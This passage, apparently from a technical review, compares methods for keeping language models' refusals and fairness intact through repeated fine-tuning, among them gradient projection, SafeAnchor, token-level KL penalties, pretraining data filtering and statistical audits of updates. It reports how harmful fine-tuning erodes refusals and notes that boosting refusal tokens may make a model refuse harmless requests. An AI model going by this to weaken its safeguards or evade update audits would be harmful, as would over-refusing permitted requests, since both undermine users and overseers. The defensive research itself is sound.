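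Yi and colleagues measured the conflict as the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The cosine was 0.02 with harmless data, −0.05 when a quarter of the data were harmful and −0.16 when all of them were. The gradient from harmless data did not oppose the safety gradient, which is further evidence that harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals through drift. Projection therefore had almost nothing to remove on harmless data, so any protection there has to come from the second part of the method, which adds a gradient that pulls the model towards its original answers on the safety examples.

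This weakness shows up when a model is retrained several times. *SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on five subjects, one after another. Its safety score, out of 100, averages measures of refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness and freedom from stereotypes.

| Method | Start | Medicine | Law | Code | Finance | Science |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary LoRA | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
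| 10% safety data mixed in | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
| Projection by Yi and colleagues | 91.4 | 84.1 | 76.2 | 67.4 | 60.5 | 54.3 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

SafeAnchor protects a set of directions instead of one. It uses 500 examples to find the directions in which changing the trainable parameters most affects safe behaviour, and removes most of the part of each update that lies along them. It also penalises changes in the model's answers to those examples. After training on each subject, it finds the directions again and tests the model on 200 harmful requests. If refusals have fallen by more than 5 per cent from their original rate, it trains the model briefly on safety examples to restore them.

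Blocking all movement along the protected directions gave a safety score of 79.6 after three subjects and lowered the average score on the new tasks from 62.7 to 58.3. Allowing some movement in less sensitive layers raised both scores, and the full method reached 85.2 for safety and 61.4 on the new tasks. Safety fell to 80.1 when the researchers didn't update the protected directions between subjects. The full method still lost about two points per subject, and its test covers only refusals, so truthfulness or fairness could decline without triggering a repair.

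Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, derive projection from the same first-order approximation as the erosion formula. Among small steps that leave a protected loss unchanged to first order, the projected gradient gives the fastest improvement. They use projection for the reverse purpose, to keep safety training from damaging general abilities. This could help a developer who restores a norm after each retraining. They don't claim that the guarantee holds beyond small steps, and Springer and colleagues argue that curvature can turn later steps back towards the protected directions.

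Freezing the parameters most relevant to safety is simpler, but Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, found that it protects a model only partly. Ordinary fine-tuning left a safety-trained Llama-2-7B with an average attack success rate of 54 per cent. Freezing 10 per cent of the parameters lowered this to 34 per cent, and freezing half lowered it to 18. They argue that safe behaviour depends on combinations of parameters, so changing the unfrozen ones can still disrupt it. When they rewrote each layer in terms of combinations that matter for safety examples, freezing 10 per cent of those combinations lowered the rate to 15.

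Projection also adds computing time. *Training Data Selection with Gradient Orthogonality for Efficient Domain Adaptation* (2026) puts the usual computing time at two to three times that of ordinary training, because projection needs a new safety gradient at every step. SafeAnchor's projection adds only about 18 per cent to the computing time of each step, because it finds the protected directions once per subject.

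### Constraining only the words that matter

A KL penalty that treats every output alike limits useful learning as much as it protects the norm. Suppose again that the effect of *x* has risen to 1.2, and that the developer penalises any change in either weight by ½*c* times its square. Training then gives *x* a weight of 1 + 0.2/(1 + *c*) and *z* a weight of 0.5/(1 + *c*). The model learns half of both the useful change and the forbidden one if *c* is 1, and a tenth of each if *c* is 9. A penalty on the weight for *z* alone would let the model learn the new effect of *x* completely.

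*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in language models. A weak KL penalty lets the words that begin a refusal become less likely, while a strong one stops the model from learning its new task. Their method, PACT, applies the penalty to only a few tokens (the words or pieces of words that a model produces one at a time). They found these by comparing Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with its base model on harmful questions and ranking tokens by how much more probable the Instruct model made them. The top ten include "I", "cannot" and "provide".

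Making the top 50 tokens more likely in the base model lowered attack success from 33.5 to 0.5 per cent, and blocking them raised it to 41.5 per cent. Boosting or blocking random tokens changed it by less than two percentage points. The test used only harmful prompts, so the boosted model may also have refused harmless requests.

They then fine-tuned the chatbot to sort news stories by topic and varied the share of harmful examples in the data. Before fine-tuning, the chatbot complied with 7 per cent of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard test.

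| Share of harmful training data | Attack success: ordinary | Attack success: PACT | Task accuracy: ordinary | Task accuracy: PACT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 8.0% | 6.0% | 90.9% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 93.0% | 9.0% | 91.2% | 89.6% |
| 10% | 95.0% | 13.5% | 89.9% | 89.1% |

PACT's largest improvement came from changing the reference model's input, not from restricting the penalty to a few tokens. With 10 per cent harmful data, a KL penalty on the whole vocabulary left attack success at 73 per cent. Restricting the penalty to the safety tokens lowered this to 69 per cent, and giving more weight to the most important tokens lowered it to 51.5. Changing the input lowered it to 10.5. In ordinary training, the reference model's input includes the harmful request and the start of a harmful answer, which makes the model less likely to refuse. PACT mixes the resulting predictions with predictions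 made without the request. A final adjustment, which weakens this correction later in the answer, raised attack success to 13.5 per cent but slightly improved task accuracy and another safety score.

The method applies only to behaviours expressed in recognisable words, such as refusals and probably "I don't know". It doesn't apply to equal treatment of men and women, because unequal advice can be written in any words. Even for refusals, the safety tokens slowly became less likely during training.

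### Removing the information

A model can't use information that it never receives and can't infer. When a constraint concerns what a model knows, and nobody needs the model to know it, developers can therefore remove the information from the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering text related to biological threats out of the pretraining data made a language model's ignorance of the subject hard to undo by fine-tuning. Filtering did not give the same lasting protection against toxic language or compliance with harmful requests, which are behaviors a model can learn without any particular fact.

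The timing of a safeguard matters because a developer can't easily remove knowledge that a model already has. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) cites a 6.9-billion-parameter model for which data filtering was ten times as resistant to adversarial fine-tuning as the best safeguards added after pretraining. It also warns that discarding whole documents loses useful text along with the unwanted passages.

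Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further by suppressing medical knowledge during pretraining. They filtered medical text out of the main training data and, between ordinary training steps, added steps that made the model worse at predicting such text. To predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model did, a billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning on them as a model that had only had filtered data. Suppression slows relearning but doesn't prevent it, so the developer has to filter the data for every later round of training too.

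Deleting the race column from the lender's data is easy, but proxies for race remain. Removing all information about sex from a general chatbot would make many of its medical answers worse. Norms such as "do not guess" don't forbid using any particular information, so there is nothing to remove.

### Changing the reward

A developer can also change the score so that the norm no longer lowers it. In the worked example, the developer would train the model to predict *y* − 0.5*z* instead of *y*. The best weight on *z* is then 0, and using a proxy for *z* doesn't raise the score either. The developer needs to know *z* for everyone in the training data to make this correction, and the new score doesn't measure accuracy on real outcomes.

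To preserve abstention, developers can give credit for "I don't know" or include unanswerable problems, as in the experiments described earlier. Reward expectation matching tries to do something similar for race and sex, though unequal answers kept some advantage. All of these methods require a score that detects violations.

| Method | Needed at every retraining | Counters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed penalty | A measure of violation and a newly tuned coefficient | Both, partly |
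| Lagrangian training | A stated limit and data on which to measure violations | Both, on cases like those data |
| Mixing | Examples close to the cases that need protection | Both, partly; fails under strong pressure |
| Projection | New safety gradients or protected directions | Mainly erosion; SafeAnchor also slows drift |
| Penalty on safety tokens | The original model and a list of tokens | Erosion; little evidence on drift |
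| Removing information | Filtering of all new data | Erosion, for norms about knowledge |
| Changing the reward | A way to detect violations and up-to-date credits | Erosion |

### Checking every update

None of these methods is certain to work, so someone has to check the model after each update. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) asks whether an auditor could instead approve a range of updates in advance. The auditor sees a sample of the current model's decisions, without knowing how the model works. The company then names a class of models it may switch to, such as random forests. In a *weak* audit, the auditor has to find one model in the class whose gap in approval rates is within ε of the current model's. In a *strong* audit, the auditor has to find every such model, which would give the company a choice of updates. Each audit may fail with probability at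 most δ.

Ajarra and Basu prove that a weak audit is always possible for a finite class of *N* models, with a sample size of the order of

(18/ε²) log(8*N*/δ).

Taken literally, this is about 86,000 decisions for a thousand models and 136,000 for a million, with ε and δ both at 0.05. The required sample grows slowly as models are added, but halving ε quadruples it.

For infinite classes, Ajarra and Basu introduce the *SP dimension*, which measures how many different ways the models in a class can treat two groups. For example, straight-line classifiers that use age and gender can produce all eight possible sets of decisions about two people of one gender and one of the other, but they count only five distinct patterns of treatment between the groups. Ajarra and Basu conclude that a weak audit is possible exactly when the SP dimension is finite, and that no audit is possible if the class has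 infinite VC dimension, meaning that for any sample size, its models can produce every possible set of decisions on some sample of that size.

The argument for infinite classes wrongly assumes that the largest sample on which a class can produce every set of decisions always includes people from both groups. That is false for a class of models that reject everyone in one group and vary only in how they treat the other. The result for finite classes doesn't depend on this assumption.

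The impossibility result concerns approving a whole class of future models, and testing one finished update is much easier. A standard bound shows that about 3,500 people from each group are enough to estimate the update's approval gap to within 5 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence, however complex the model is. An update that preserves the old model's gap may still be unfair, because that gap may have been unfair to begin with.

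It is hard to tell whether an update has changed a gap between groups. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) compares the old and new models on the same people and shows that random error inflates small gaps, because a gap counts as positive whichever group it favours. In one example, the old model catches 50 per cent of the true cases in both groups, and the new one catches 50 per cent in one group and 55 per cent in the other. With samples of 2,000 and 500, the audit finds an average increase of about 3 points instead of the true 5. Averaging over ten periods makes the estimate more stable but no more accurate.

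The choice of statistical method also affects whether an audit reaches the right conclusion. Ceross and Zhu simulated 2,000 audits and calculated the margins of error in two standard ways from the same data. Switching from one to the other raised the number of correct conclusions from 78 to 376 and the number of wrong ones from 3 to 43. Of those 43, 13 were conclusions that disparity had fallen when it had not. Ceross and Zhu recommend that auditors decide beforehand how large a change matters and report each group's results separately, to show whether a gap shrank because one group became worse off.

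An auditor can also test whether an update changed anything outside its intended scope. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) gives a method for doing this by comparing the old and new models' outputs, without needing labelled answers. If nothing outside the scope has changed, 451 samples are enough to certify with 95 per cent confidence that at most 2 per cent of outputs there differ. If 1 per cent have changed, the same certification takes about 3,600 samples. But if only 1 per cent of the requests being sampled from test the norm, an update could change the response to every one of them and still pass. The auditor should therefore sample those requests separately.

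Repeated audits need a fixed standard. If a company compares each monthly version with the previous one and tolerates a one-point increase in the fairness gap, the gap can grow by 12 points in a year without a failed audit. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) describes this kind of gradual decline and proposes dividing one allowance for error among all the audits. If each of 12 independent audits has a 5 per cent chance of a wrong result, the chance of at least one wrong result in the year is 46 per cent. Dividing a total allowance of 5 per cent among the audits keeps that chance at or below 5 per cent. Later audits then need larger samples, but the required size grows only logarithmically with the number of updates if each successive share of the allowance shrinks slowly enough.
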